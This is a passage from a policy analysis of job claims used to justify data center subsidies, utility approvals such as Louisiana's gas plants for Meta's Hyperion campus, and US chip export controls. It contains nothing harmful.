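Local opposition has also given companies a reason to ask for smaller subsidies. In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask local governments to lower their property tax rates for its data centers. This makes commercial sense if a tax break is small compared with the investment and angry residents can delay or stop the project. The promise also removes one of the main objections to a center with few employees, since the town collects the full tax. But it covers only local property tax, and a company that makes such a promise can still claim a state sales tax exemption on billions of dollars of servers.

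### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain's national government has taken a more direct role in choosing sites. In January 2025 it announced AI Growth Zones, areas where data center developers get help with planning permission and access to power. The first site it chose was Culham, in Oxfordshire. Faster grid connections could have more influence on where companies build than a typical American tax break does, because electricity matters so much to them.

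The UK government has promoted its AI Growth Zones partly with job figures. In September 2025 it said that a zone in North East England could bring up to £30 billion of investment and more than 5,000 jobs. That is about £6 million per job, which is plausible for data centers even if all the jobs are permanent. Some of the jobs may have been promised before, because one of the zone's sites is at Blyth, where the investment firm Blackstone had already announced a £10 billion data center project in 2024 with a forecast of 4,000 jobs, including 1,200 in construction.

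It is too early to compare the figure of 5,000 jobs with permanent employment in the zone. JLARC puts construction of a single building at 12 to 18 months, so a data center begun on the day of the announcement would only now be nearing completion, and a £30 billion program would take much longer.

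## How job promises affect electricity decisions

A data center can get a subsidy through its electricity bill as well as its tax bill. When a utility builds power plants and lines for one large customer, households and other businesses may pay part of the cost. State regulators decide whether they do, and utilities often cite the customer's job promises as evidence that the project benefits the public. In Louisiana, regulators approved three gas plants for a Meta data center partly because of the promised jobs. A year later, they voted against requiring Meta to substantiate its job figures.

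### What the regulator decides

Most American households can't choose who delivers their electricity, so a state commission regulates what the utility charges. The commission usually lets a utility recover the cost of a new plant plus a return on its investment. Utilities can therefore raise their earnings substantially by building for data centers, as Energy Connects' *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* explains. This gives them little reason to question a customer's forecasts.

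When a utility wants to build a plant for a data center, the commission typically has to answer four questions:

1. Does the utility need the plant? The answer depends on how much power the customer says it will use.
2. Does the plant serve the public interest? Jobs and tax revenue come in here, because the legal standard is broad.
3. Is it the cheapest adequate option? Many states require competitive bidding to find out.
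4. Who pays for it, and what happens if the customer leaves?

Jobs are relevant only to the second question. They don't make the demand forecast more accurate or pay for the plant. But a commissioner who believes that a project will transform a poor region may be less strict about the other three questions.

The fourth question matters most to households. Suppose a utility builds a plant for a data center that expects to use 500 megawatts. The plant has fixed costs of $150 million a year for 30 years, which the utility owes whether or not the plant runs. The data center pays $300,000 a year per megawatt, which covers the fixed costs exactly. The utility also serves a million households, and in this example they pay whatever the data center doesn't.

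| What happens | Data center pays | Other buyers pay | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses 500 megawatts | $150 million | $0 | $0 a year |
| It uses 300 megawatts | $90 million | $0 | $60 a year |
| It uses 300 but must pay for at least 80% of 500 | $120 million | $0 | $30 a year |
| It closes, and the utility sells the capacity at a discount | $0 | $100 million | $50 a year |
| It closes, and nobody wants the capacity | $0 | $0 | $150 a year |

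If the data center has 100 employees earning $76,000 each, its payroll is $7.6 million a year, about an eighth of the $60 million shortfall in the second row.

The data center could also lower household bills. If it paid $170 million, the extra $20 million could go toward power lines that everyone uses, and each household would save $20 a year. The effect on bills depends on what the data center pays and what it costs to serve, not on how many people work there.

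### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's Hyperion campus is in Richland Parish, a rural part of northeastern Louisiana. In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, applied to build three gas plants for the campus, with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts. The plants would cost about $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

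In a statement published by New Louisiana, Jean-Paul Coussan, one of Louisiana's five public service commissioners, said Meta's $10 billion data center would support 5,000 construction jobs and 500 operational jobs. News From The States reports that Meta has not guaranteed that the 500 jobs will be permanent. A 2024 state law lets a data center avoid state and local sales tax for 20 years if it invests $200 million and creates 50 jobs, a tenth of the number Meta promised. Entergy has also sought about $237 million in property tax relief, according to The Hayride's *Meta, Entergy in deal to triple power to Hyperion data center* (2026).

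Entergy told regulators that a delay might lead Meta to build in another state, and the regulators sped up the case, according to Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. Entergy negotiated a settlement with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. In Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), these parties asked the commissioners to decide the case themselves instead of sending it back to an administrative law judge. They argued that Meta's investment would bring money and jobs to a region with high poverty.

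The Louisiana Public Service Commission approved the settlement by 4 votes to 1 on August 20, 2025. The motion described the project as a great opportunity to provide "stimulus and jobs" (Louisiana Public Service Commission, *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session*, 2025). Foster Campbell, who made the motion and represents the area, told the meeting that some parishes there were among the poorest in the country and that East Carroll Parish had lost 21 percent of its people in ten years (Louisiana Public Service Commission, transcript, 2025).

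An Entergy executive wrote the motion, according to records described in WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026), so the utility that would profit from the plants helped write the commission's public reasons for approving them. Campbell may well have believed everything in the motion.

Jobs were prominent in the argument for approval but not in the conditions. The main terms of the settlement give other customers some real protection:

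- Entergy can't charge them for transmission upgrades that only the data center needs.
- The commission can review construction costs and refuse to let Entergy recover wasteful ones.
- Entergy must enforce Meta's financial guarantees, and if the customer leaves early, the commission has to approve how Entergy uses the termination fee.
- Entergy must report on construction every quarter and on the data center's power use every year, though the reports on power use are confidential.

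None of these terms requires Meta to create a job or report how many it has created. The settlement also exempts the plants from competitive bidding and lets Entergy ask other customers to cover a shortfall if the money it has set aside from Meta's payments runs out. The commission did not approve Entergy's contract with Meta's subsidiary, Laidley, although the protection for households depends heavily on that contract.

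That contract lasts 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, while the plants should last 30 years. Its minimum monthly charges are supposed to cover the yearly cost of the new equipment, but only while the contract is in force. Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted no, has warned that households could be left paying for the plants after Meta leaves.

Entergy has a reasonable answer, because its resource plan already assumed it would need four new generators between 2041 and 2044 to serve other customers. If Meta left after 15 years, the three plants could take the place of some of the planned generators, and households would be paying for capacity they needed anyway. This argument depends on a forecast of demand almost two decades ahead, and it doesn't apply if Meta leaves much sooner.

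Meta has since made it easier to leave by selling 80 percent of the data center to a venture backed by the investment firm Blue Owl and renting the campus on leases that Meta can end every four years. Laidley still owes the minimum charges and termination fees if Meta moves out, so Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), filed for two groups that opposed the plants, overstates the problem when it calls the 15-year contract "no protection at all". But Laidley's new parent has no assets beyond the data center, and the motion reasonably asks whether Meta's guarantee still covers a company Meta no longer controls. The commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

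### Seven more plants

In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced seven more gas plants for the campus. S&P Global reports that they would add 5.2 gigawatts and cost $12.9 billion. Together with the first three plants, they would increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Entergy's argument about replacing generators in the 2040s is much weaker for ten plants than for three.

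Opponents subpoenaed Meta for the evidence behind its job and power forecasts. WRKF (2026) reports that their lawyer said Entergy had effectively conceded that it "just took" Meta's numbers. An administrative law judge recommended that Meta hand over the information. In August the commissioners rejected her recommendation 3 to 1, according to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). Meta had argued that the information was proprietary and that the commission didn't need it to decide the case. Coussan said the media had already reported the job numbers, according to the Louisiana Radio Network.

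Meta's argument would be stronger if the commission had judged the first three plants only on cost and reliability. But the motion approving them cited jobs, so opponents could fairly ask where the job figures came from. They can't find out from media reports, which mostly repeat what Meta and state officials have announced.

The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Consumer and environmental groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). One of the three approved plants has gone over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*).

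### Jobs per megawatt

If a region has limited power for new employers, it makes sense to compare their jobs per megawatt. De Soto, Kansas, allows a direct comparison between a planned data center and a Panasonic battery factory. Evergy, the local utility, expected the factory to need 200 to 250 megawatts.

| Project | Permanent jobs promised | Power | Jobs per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, De Soto | 50 | 600 MW | 0.08 |
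| Hyperion, original plan | 500 | 2,262 MW | 0.2 |
| Aluminum smelter, Oklahoma | 1,000 | About 1,200 MW | 0.8 |
| Battery factory, De Soto | 3,000–4,000 | 200–250 MW | 12–20 |

The Hyperion row uses the capacity of the first three gas plants, because Entergy kept Meta's power forecast out of the public record. Emirates Global Aluminium plans to build the smelter. Its power use is an estimate, based on 750,000 tonnes of metal a year at about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne.

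Smelters are known for using a lot of electricity, but this one would employ about four times as many people per megawatt as Hyperion and ten times as many as the De Soto data center. The battery factory would employ at least 140 times as many as the data center next to it. If the goal is employment, a utility that can serve only one of the two should choose the factory.

Jobs per megawatt matter much less where a utility can expand easily and the data center pays the full cost. In that case the data center doesn't take power from another employer, and it may help pay for the existing grid.

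### Whether data centers raise household bills

Economists disagree about whether data centers have raised electricity prices. Yue and Zeng applied the county comparison from their employment study to electricity prices and found that prices rose about 5 percent after a data center opened. This evidence is early, and it is clearest in some counties that got few wider economic benefits. Utilities also tend to charge the same rates across many counties, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a data center in one of them.

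Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compare states from 2015 to 2024 and estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowers residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities.

A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers look for places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, as Alvarez and colleagues did. They predicted data center growth from the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which could not have been influenced by electricity prices in 2024. Fiber-optic cables often run along interstates, so states with more miles of planned highway later attracted more data centers.

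They propose the same mechanism as in the favorable case of the earlier example. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and plants that cost the same no matter how much power customers use. A large new customer spreads those costs over more kilowatt-hours, which lowers the average price. If new plants also cost less per unit than the old ones, the price falls further.

This could well have happened in the 2010s, when demand for electricity was flat and many grids had spare capacity. But the economists' equation uses logarithms, so their estimate implies a fall of about 2.4 percent for a doubling, not 3.5 percent. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimated effect is half as large, and a simpler comparison of changes within each state puts it close to zero.

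The instrument has a weakness too. Among states with the same population and economic output, those with more planned highway are mostly larger in area, and they may have cheap power for other reasons, such as open land for wind farms. Watten and colleagues got similar results after accounting for new wind, solar and gas capacity, which partly answers this objection.

The two studies may differ partly because one looks at counties and the other at states. If a utility has to upgrade a local substation, nearby customers may pay more even as the state average falls. Timing could also matter, because a utility often pays for new equipment before the data center uses all of it. But timing doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Watten and colleagues found that the price reduction takes time to appear, while Alvarez and colleagues, using their own instrument, found price increases that emerge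 later.

Neither result reliably predicts what will happen over the next few years. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could be reversed by shortages of gas turbines and transformers, or by utilities building for data centers that never arrive. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models what would happen in Texas if 371 announced projects added 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Building gas plants near the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

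About two-thirds of the Texas increase comes from higher wholesale prices and a third from transmission lines. So a data center can pay for all the transmission lines that serve it and still raise its neighbors' bills by competing with them for power. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected the AI buildout would raise electricity costs nationally by 6 percent between 2026 and 2027 and another 3 percent by 2028.

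### Power costs across 13 states

The clearest sign of this competition is in PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next.

PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the second auction without data centers and got a total of about $5.4 billion. It therefore attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent of the actual cost, to data center demand. Plant retirements and new rules on how much capacity each plant can sell also raised prices. These causes reinforced one another, so data centers alone might not have added $9.3 billion in a market with plenty of spare plants.

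These auctions spread the cost of a data center much more widely than its jobs. A household in New Jersey can pay more for electricity because of data center demand in Virginia, where the construction crews and technicians work. Virginia's regulators can count those jobs as a benefit to their state without having to count the higher bills in New Jersey.

JLARC forecast in 2024 that Virginia's electricity demand could double within ten years, mainly because of data centers, if the state could build enough power plants and transmission lines. It found that data centers were paying their share of costs at the time, but estimated that a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, not counting inflation. Virginia's new tax on data centers' electricity raises money for the state budget but doesn't lower household bills.

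### Large-load tariffs

Many states now require large electricity users to accept terms that protect other customers. A large-load tariff sets standard rates and conditions for these users, usually including a minimum payment, a long contract and an exit fee. Together, these three terms address the second and fourth rows of the earlier table.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centers above 25 MW | New users of 25 MW or more with steady demand |
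| Minimum payment | 85% of the capacity they sign up for | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants |
| Contract | 12 years, including a ramp-up period | 14 years |
| Start | 2025 | January 2027 |

According to Watten and colleagues, Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also pursued minimum bills or long contracts. But coverage is still uneven in late 2026. Louisiana relied on a negotiated contract for Hyperion, and Virginia's new terms won't start until next month. Seven large technology companies signed a White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" in March 2026, but state commissions still have to write the rates to put it into effect.

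Ohio's experience suggests that these tariffs can improve forecasts of electricity demand as well as protect households. Data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000 after its tariff took effect. Some developers had probably requested power in several places while planning to build in only one. A developer that has to pay for 85 percent of the power it requests has a strong reason to request only what it needs. A developer that overstates its job forecast to a utility commission faces no comparable consequence.

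The tariffs' 12- or 14-year contracts cover less than half the life of a 30-year gas plant, so households still carry the risk in the later years. Minimum payments to one utility also do little to stop data centers from driving up wholesale prices across a region, as in PJM and the Texas model.

### Federal orders

The federal government has mostly justified its support for data centers on grounds other than jobs. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers and the power equipment they need. A project can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or has at least $500 million in committed investment. The order's stated reasons are national security, economic prosperity and scientific leadership, and it sets no minimum number of jobs.

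Trump's orders on energy production cite jobs. When he declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, he argued that developing the country's resources would create jobs. An April 2025 order supporting coal listed high-paying jobs among its aims and data centers among the sources of new demand. Both orders say the jobs would come from producing energy, a claim that is easier to defend for a coal mine than for a data center.

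The Department of Energy has also ordered aging power plants to stay open. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to keep running, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. The department relied on a law that covers emergencies such as electricity shortages, so it had to justify the order by the risk of a shortage in the region rather than by the jobs at the plant.

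Keeping the Campbell plant open cost its owner, Consumers Energy, a net $80 million by the end of September 2025. Federal regulators let the company recover such costs from customers across the northern and central parts of the Midwestern grid, which covers several states. Those customers pay whether or not a new data center or its jobs come to their area.

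## How jobs arguments enter chip export controls

The federal government also restricts which foreign buyers can get data center chips, on national security grounds, and chipmakers argue that Americans lose jobs as a result. The largest estimate, by the think tank ITIF, is more than half a million jobs, but it assumes that American companies lose the whole Chinese market for every kind of chip. The controls in force are much narrower, and Nvidia, the best-known company they affect, has grown enormously under them.

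### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US license to send China the most powerful AI chips or the tools for making advanced chips. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can restrict sales of processors that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. A separate Entity List names foreign companies that need a license for a much wider range of American goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

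US officials can approve exports of some chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that they would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that is two generations old. Officials now review each application individually.

On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting Chinese companies' ability to get around the controls by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a seller to get a license if it knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison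 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s to China by then. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Some of the lost sales are therefore due to China's restrictions, and a looser American policy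 might not bring them back.

### From lost sales to lost jobs

The industry argues that controls reduce sales, leaving companies less money for research and investment, so they employ fewer people and lose their technical lead. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued in an April interview that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". When the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, John Neuffer, warned that it would do lasting damage by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Both statements emphasize markets and leadership, while the job figures come mostly from think tanks and business groups.

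ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) has the most detailed estimate. It starts from the $318 billion that American chip companies earned in 2024 and the 345,000 people they employed in the United States, which is about $922,000 of revenue per job. It assumes that employment moves in proportion to revenue:

industry jobs lost = lost revenue ÷ revenue per job

ITIF then adds 5.7 jobs elsewhere in the economy for each job in the industry. Its inputs give these results for the first year:

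| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost revenue | Chip industry jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | 8,300 | 47,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | 20,800 | 119,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | 41,600 | 237,000 |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | 83,200 | 474,000 |

The half-million figure comes from the bottom row. ITIF calls it hypothetical and says the government has imposed only limited controls. More than half of the $76.7 billion is for memory chips, sensors and other products outside the main logic categories, and most of those have little to do with AI.

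The other jobs depend on the Semiconductor Industry Association's multiplier, which adds 5.7 jobs for each semiconductor job. Counting the original job, the total is 6.7, the same ratio as in the association's 2021 forecast for chip subsidies. If that forecast exaggerated the jobs that a new fab would support, ITIF's estimate also exaggerates the jobs that lost sales would eliminate. The multiplier also leaves out any new jobs that laid-off workers find.

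ITIF's longer-run figures measure jobs that would never be created, rather than layoffs. Its model projects that the industry would employ about 370,000 people ten years after a complete break with China, compared with nearly 500,000 without the break. That would be a serious loss of growth, but still more people than the industry employed in 2024.

Earlier estimates of job losses were smaller. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce factsheet estimated that losing all chip sales to China would eliminate $83 billion in revenue and 124,000 jobs. The revenue loss is slightly larger than ITIF's, but the job loss is less than a quarter of ITIF's 557,000. The Chamber's figure also seems to cover some related production outside the industry, so most of the difference probably comes from the multiplier. ITIF (2019) estimated that broad controls on emerging technologies would threaten between 18,000 and 74,000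 jobs, depending on how many technologies the government restricted.

### Whether controls reduce sales and hiring

Nvidia's sales in China grew after the first controls, from about $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to about $17 billion two years later, according to its annual reports. The growth came partly from weaker chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. China's share of its revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. In April 2025 the US government restricted one of the weaker chips, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Controls can therefore cost a company money quickly, but how much depends on whether it can redesign its product or find another buyer.

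Nvidia has had no trouble finding buyers. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so the licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of the total. The company expects around $130 billion in the following quarter without licensed sales to China, an increase about six times the size of those sales.

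Nvidia's hiring also fits ITIF's formula poorly, because a chip designer needs roughly the same engineering team whether it sells one million copies of a chip or two million. Between January 2023 and January 2025, Nvidia's yearly revenue grew almost fivefold, while its workforce rose from about 26,000 to 36,000. If employment had grown in proportion to revenue, Nvidia would have had about 127,000 employees.

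At ITIF's average of $922,000 in revenue per job, losing $2.4 billion a quarter would eliminate about 10,400 jobs. At Nvidia's own revenue per employee in early 2025, it would eliminate about 2,650, some of them outside the United States. Nvidia's revenue has since more than tripled, so even 2,650 is probably too high.

Other companies have suffered more. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, compared American companies whose Chinese customers went onto BIS lists with companies in the same industry and size group whose customers didn't. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment fell 6.6 percent relative to the others. Their share prices dropped 2.5 percent more than the market's movements would predict, a total loss of $130 billion in market value.

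The suppliers also lost Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because those customers might have passed goods on to companies that were. The suppliers didn't make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. This is good evidence that controls can reduce employment at the companies they affect. It also gives ITIF's formula some support, because employment fell 6.6 percent and revenue fell 8.6 percent, which is close to proportional.

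The result is harder to apply to AI chips because the study covers all industries, most of the controls in it blocked sales to particular customers, and its company accounts end in 2022, the year the main AI chip controls began. Company accounts usually report employees worldwide, so the 6.6 percent does not measure American jobs. In their main analysis of company accounts, Crosignani and colleagues left out cases where a customer's first listing affected the supplier's share price less than a later one did. They say the full sample gives similar but noisier results.

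The biggest difference is demand. A supplier that loses a Chinese telecom customer in an ordinary year may have nobody else to sell to, but buyers have been competing for AI chips since 2023. If that demand collapsed, Nvidia's position would be much more like that of the companies in the New York Fed study.

### Whether lower sales reduce research

American chip companies spend nearly 18 percent of their revenue on research and development. ITIF applies that percentage to the sales they would lose in a complete break with China and concludes that research spending would fall by about $14 billion a year, or a quarter. A smaller research budget would matter more in the long run than a round of layoffs, because chipmakers compete to design the next generation of chips first.

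So far, the companies affected by the 2022 controls have spent more on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Those affected by the 2022 controls raised their research spending by 68 percent in the following two years, while the others raised theirs by 27 percent. After the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, both groups raised research spending by about 30 percent.

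Controls almost certainly didn't cause the larger increase. The government restricted AI chips because they were valuable, and their makers' business was about to surge. Research spending might have grown even faster with full access to China. But the comparison does rule out the simplest version of the industry's argument, that controls force companies to cut research. The New York Fed study also found no significant fall in capital spending at the affected suppliers.

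The long-term argument is stronger. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that suppliers in other countries sold more to them. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that foreign customers may avoid American suppliers if they expect more restrictions, and that chipmakers need large volumes to cover their costs. A Chinese chipmaker with a protected home market could eventually compete with American companies elsewhere. Two years of research budgets can't show whether this will happen. China was trying to replace American chips anyway, and its restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it would continue even if Washington approved every sale.

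### Where the jobs are

An H200 sold to a Chinese company supports very little American factory work. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from South Korea. Nvidia's American employees design the chip, write its software and sell it. Most of that work is finished before the first unit ships, so extra sales to China require few additional workers, though they bring profit and perhaps future research jobs.

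American fabs are slowly taking on more of Nvidia's chip production. TSMC's Arizona fab began producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the chips still needed advanced packaging in Taiwan at the time. If American fabs' share grows, an export sale will support more American jobs. But for now, demand outside China is strong enough that TSMC's American fabs don't depend on Chinese buyers.

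Jobs are a better argument against controls on chipmaking tools. Companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research build large machines, partly in the United States, and China has been one of their biggest markets. In October 2025 Applied Materials said that wider export restrictions would cost it about $600 million in revenue over the next year. Later that month it announced that it would cut 4 percent of its workforce, about 1,400 people. It attributed the cuts to automation and shifts in where it needed staff, so they aren't clear evidence that the restrictions led to layoffs. ITIF's estimate excludes these companies because it covers only chip sales.

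### Chips for American buyers

Supporters of controls argue that a chip sold to China is one that an American company can't buy. When TSMC has no spare capacity, an export ban may not reduce Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia can use the same capacity to make chips for American customers, and its employees keep their jobs.

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft supported the proposal, which would have improved its access to chips. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist and that the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Congress left the provision out of the final law.

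BIS adopted part of the idea anyway. Under its January 2026 rule, a company applying to sell H200s to China has to certify that American buyers have enough supply and that the sale won't take factory capacity from them. For each product, the company also can't ship more than half as much computing power to China as it has sold to American customers. These conditions protect access to chips and don't include an employment test.

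Keeping the chips in the United States would create few permanent jobs. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, with their servers and cooling, would need roughly 800 megawatts. At the staffing ratios planned for the data centers in De Soto and Louisiana, a center that size would employ about 70 to 180 people. Construction would employ many more, but only temporarily. Supporters of domestic priority have a stronger argument that American researchers and startups need the computing power.

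### Security against employment

The controls are officially meant to limit China's military and intelligence capabilities. The November rule lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things advanced AI could assist. Supporters argue that preventing even a small part of this would justify losing a few thousand jobs, and that the government could help the workers directly.

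Opponents of the controls usually argue that selling chips to China serves American security, rather than that jobs matter more than security. They say that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software remain dependent on an American company, and that the profits pay for American research. The disagreement is mostly about whether Chinese companies would gain more from the chips than the United States would gain from the revenue and influence. Employment estimates can't settle that question, though they help measure the economic harm from the controls.

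Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu and colleagues in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave the United States better off, even after counting the losses to its own companies. Crosignani and colleagues propose combining controls with policies that raise domestic demand for the restricted products. The AI boom has raised domestic demand for Nvidia's chips without any new policy.

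### Reasons officials gave

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested. Chipmakers had warned about the economic damage, so concern for jobs may have influenced the decision, but BIS did not cite jobs as a reason.

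In July 2025 Nvidia said that the U.S. government would again allow sales of its H20 chip to China, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there. According to Nvidia, Huang had told President Trump and other policymakers that he supported their efforts to create jobs. But the public explanations for the deal were about trade, technology and money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the resumed sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology.

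Trump cited jobs when he announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. He wrote that the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing", and that making Nvidia design weaker chips for China had hurt American workers. This is the clearest case of a president using employment to defend looser controls, though the jobs argument is weak because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The post also mentioned the government's 25 percent share of the sales, and AsiaOne reports that the decision followed a summit with China's president and months of lobbying by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. The post shows that Trump thought jobs would help justify the decision publicly, but not how much they influenced it.

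By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) doesn't mention jobs when it describes the November 2026 rule. It gives the rule's purpose as protecting sensitive technology and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal that raised concerns about Nvidia chips reaching China and led to Huang's resignation. The rule's exemption for companies based in the United States protects the commercial interests of American cloud providers expanding in Southeast Asia, but any effect on American employment is a guess.

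### Chips in return for investment

The administration has also used access to chips to attract foreign money. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import large numbers of advanced AI chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The White House promoted the wider set of Emirati deals partly with job figures, including the 1,000 jobs promised at the Oklahoma aluminum smelter. But the smelter doesn't need AI chips, so its jobs are little evidence of the chip agreement's value. At the ratios in De Soto and Louisiana, each gigawatt of matching data centers would bring about 80 to 220 permanent jobs. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati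 company, and Humain, a Saudi one. It emphasized the security and reporting conditions. Any influence the job figures had on the export licenses is therefore an inference.

### Tariffs and the Taiwan agreement

The 25 percent payment on H200 sales is an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would raise about $600 million. The detour creates some shipping and testing work in the United States, but the chips are still made in a Taiwanese fab.

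Trump imposed this tariff in January 2026 under a law that lets him restrict imports for national security. It exempted chips for American data centers, which would otherwise have become more expensive to build.

A broad chip tariff would be more directly connected to manufacturing jobs, because it would give companies a reason to build fabs in the United States. It would also raise costs for every business that buys computers. ITIF (2025) estimated that a sustained 25 percent tariff would slow American growth by 0.76 percent over ten years and reduce other tax revenue by more than the tariff raised. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (ITIF 2026) assumes that businesses and consumers buy 1.15 percent less technology for every 1 percent increase in its price. Any new jobs in fabs would therefore come with losses among companies that use chips.

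In an agreement announced in January 2026, Taiwan negotiated a partial exemption from a broad chip tariff. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. While building an American fab, a company could import up to two and a half times the fab's planned capacity without paying the tariff, so a company building a fab designed for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000.

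The Commerce Department said the agreement would bring chip production to the United States and create high-paying jobs. The jobs argument fits this policy much better than it fits H200 exports, because the exemption depends on building factories that will employ people. But the exemption is based on planned capacity and sets no minimum number of employees. Samsung and Intel have both announced fabs and then delayed opening them by a long time.

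### A subsidy with a limit on China

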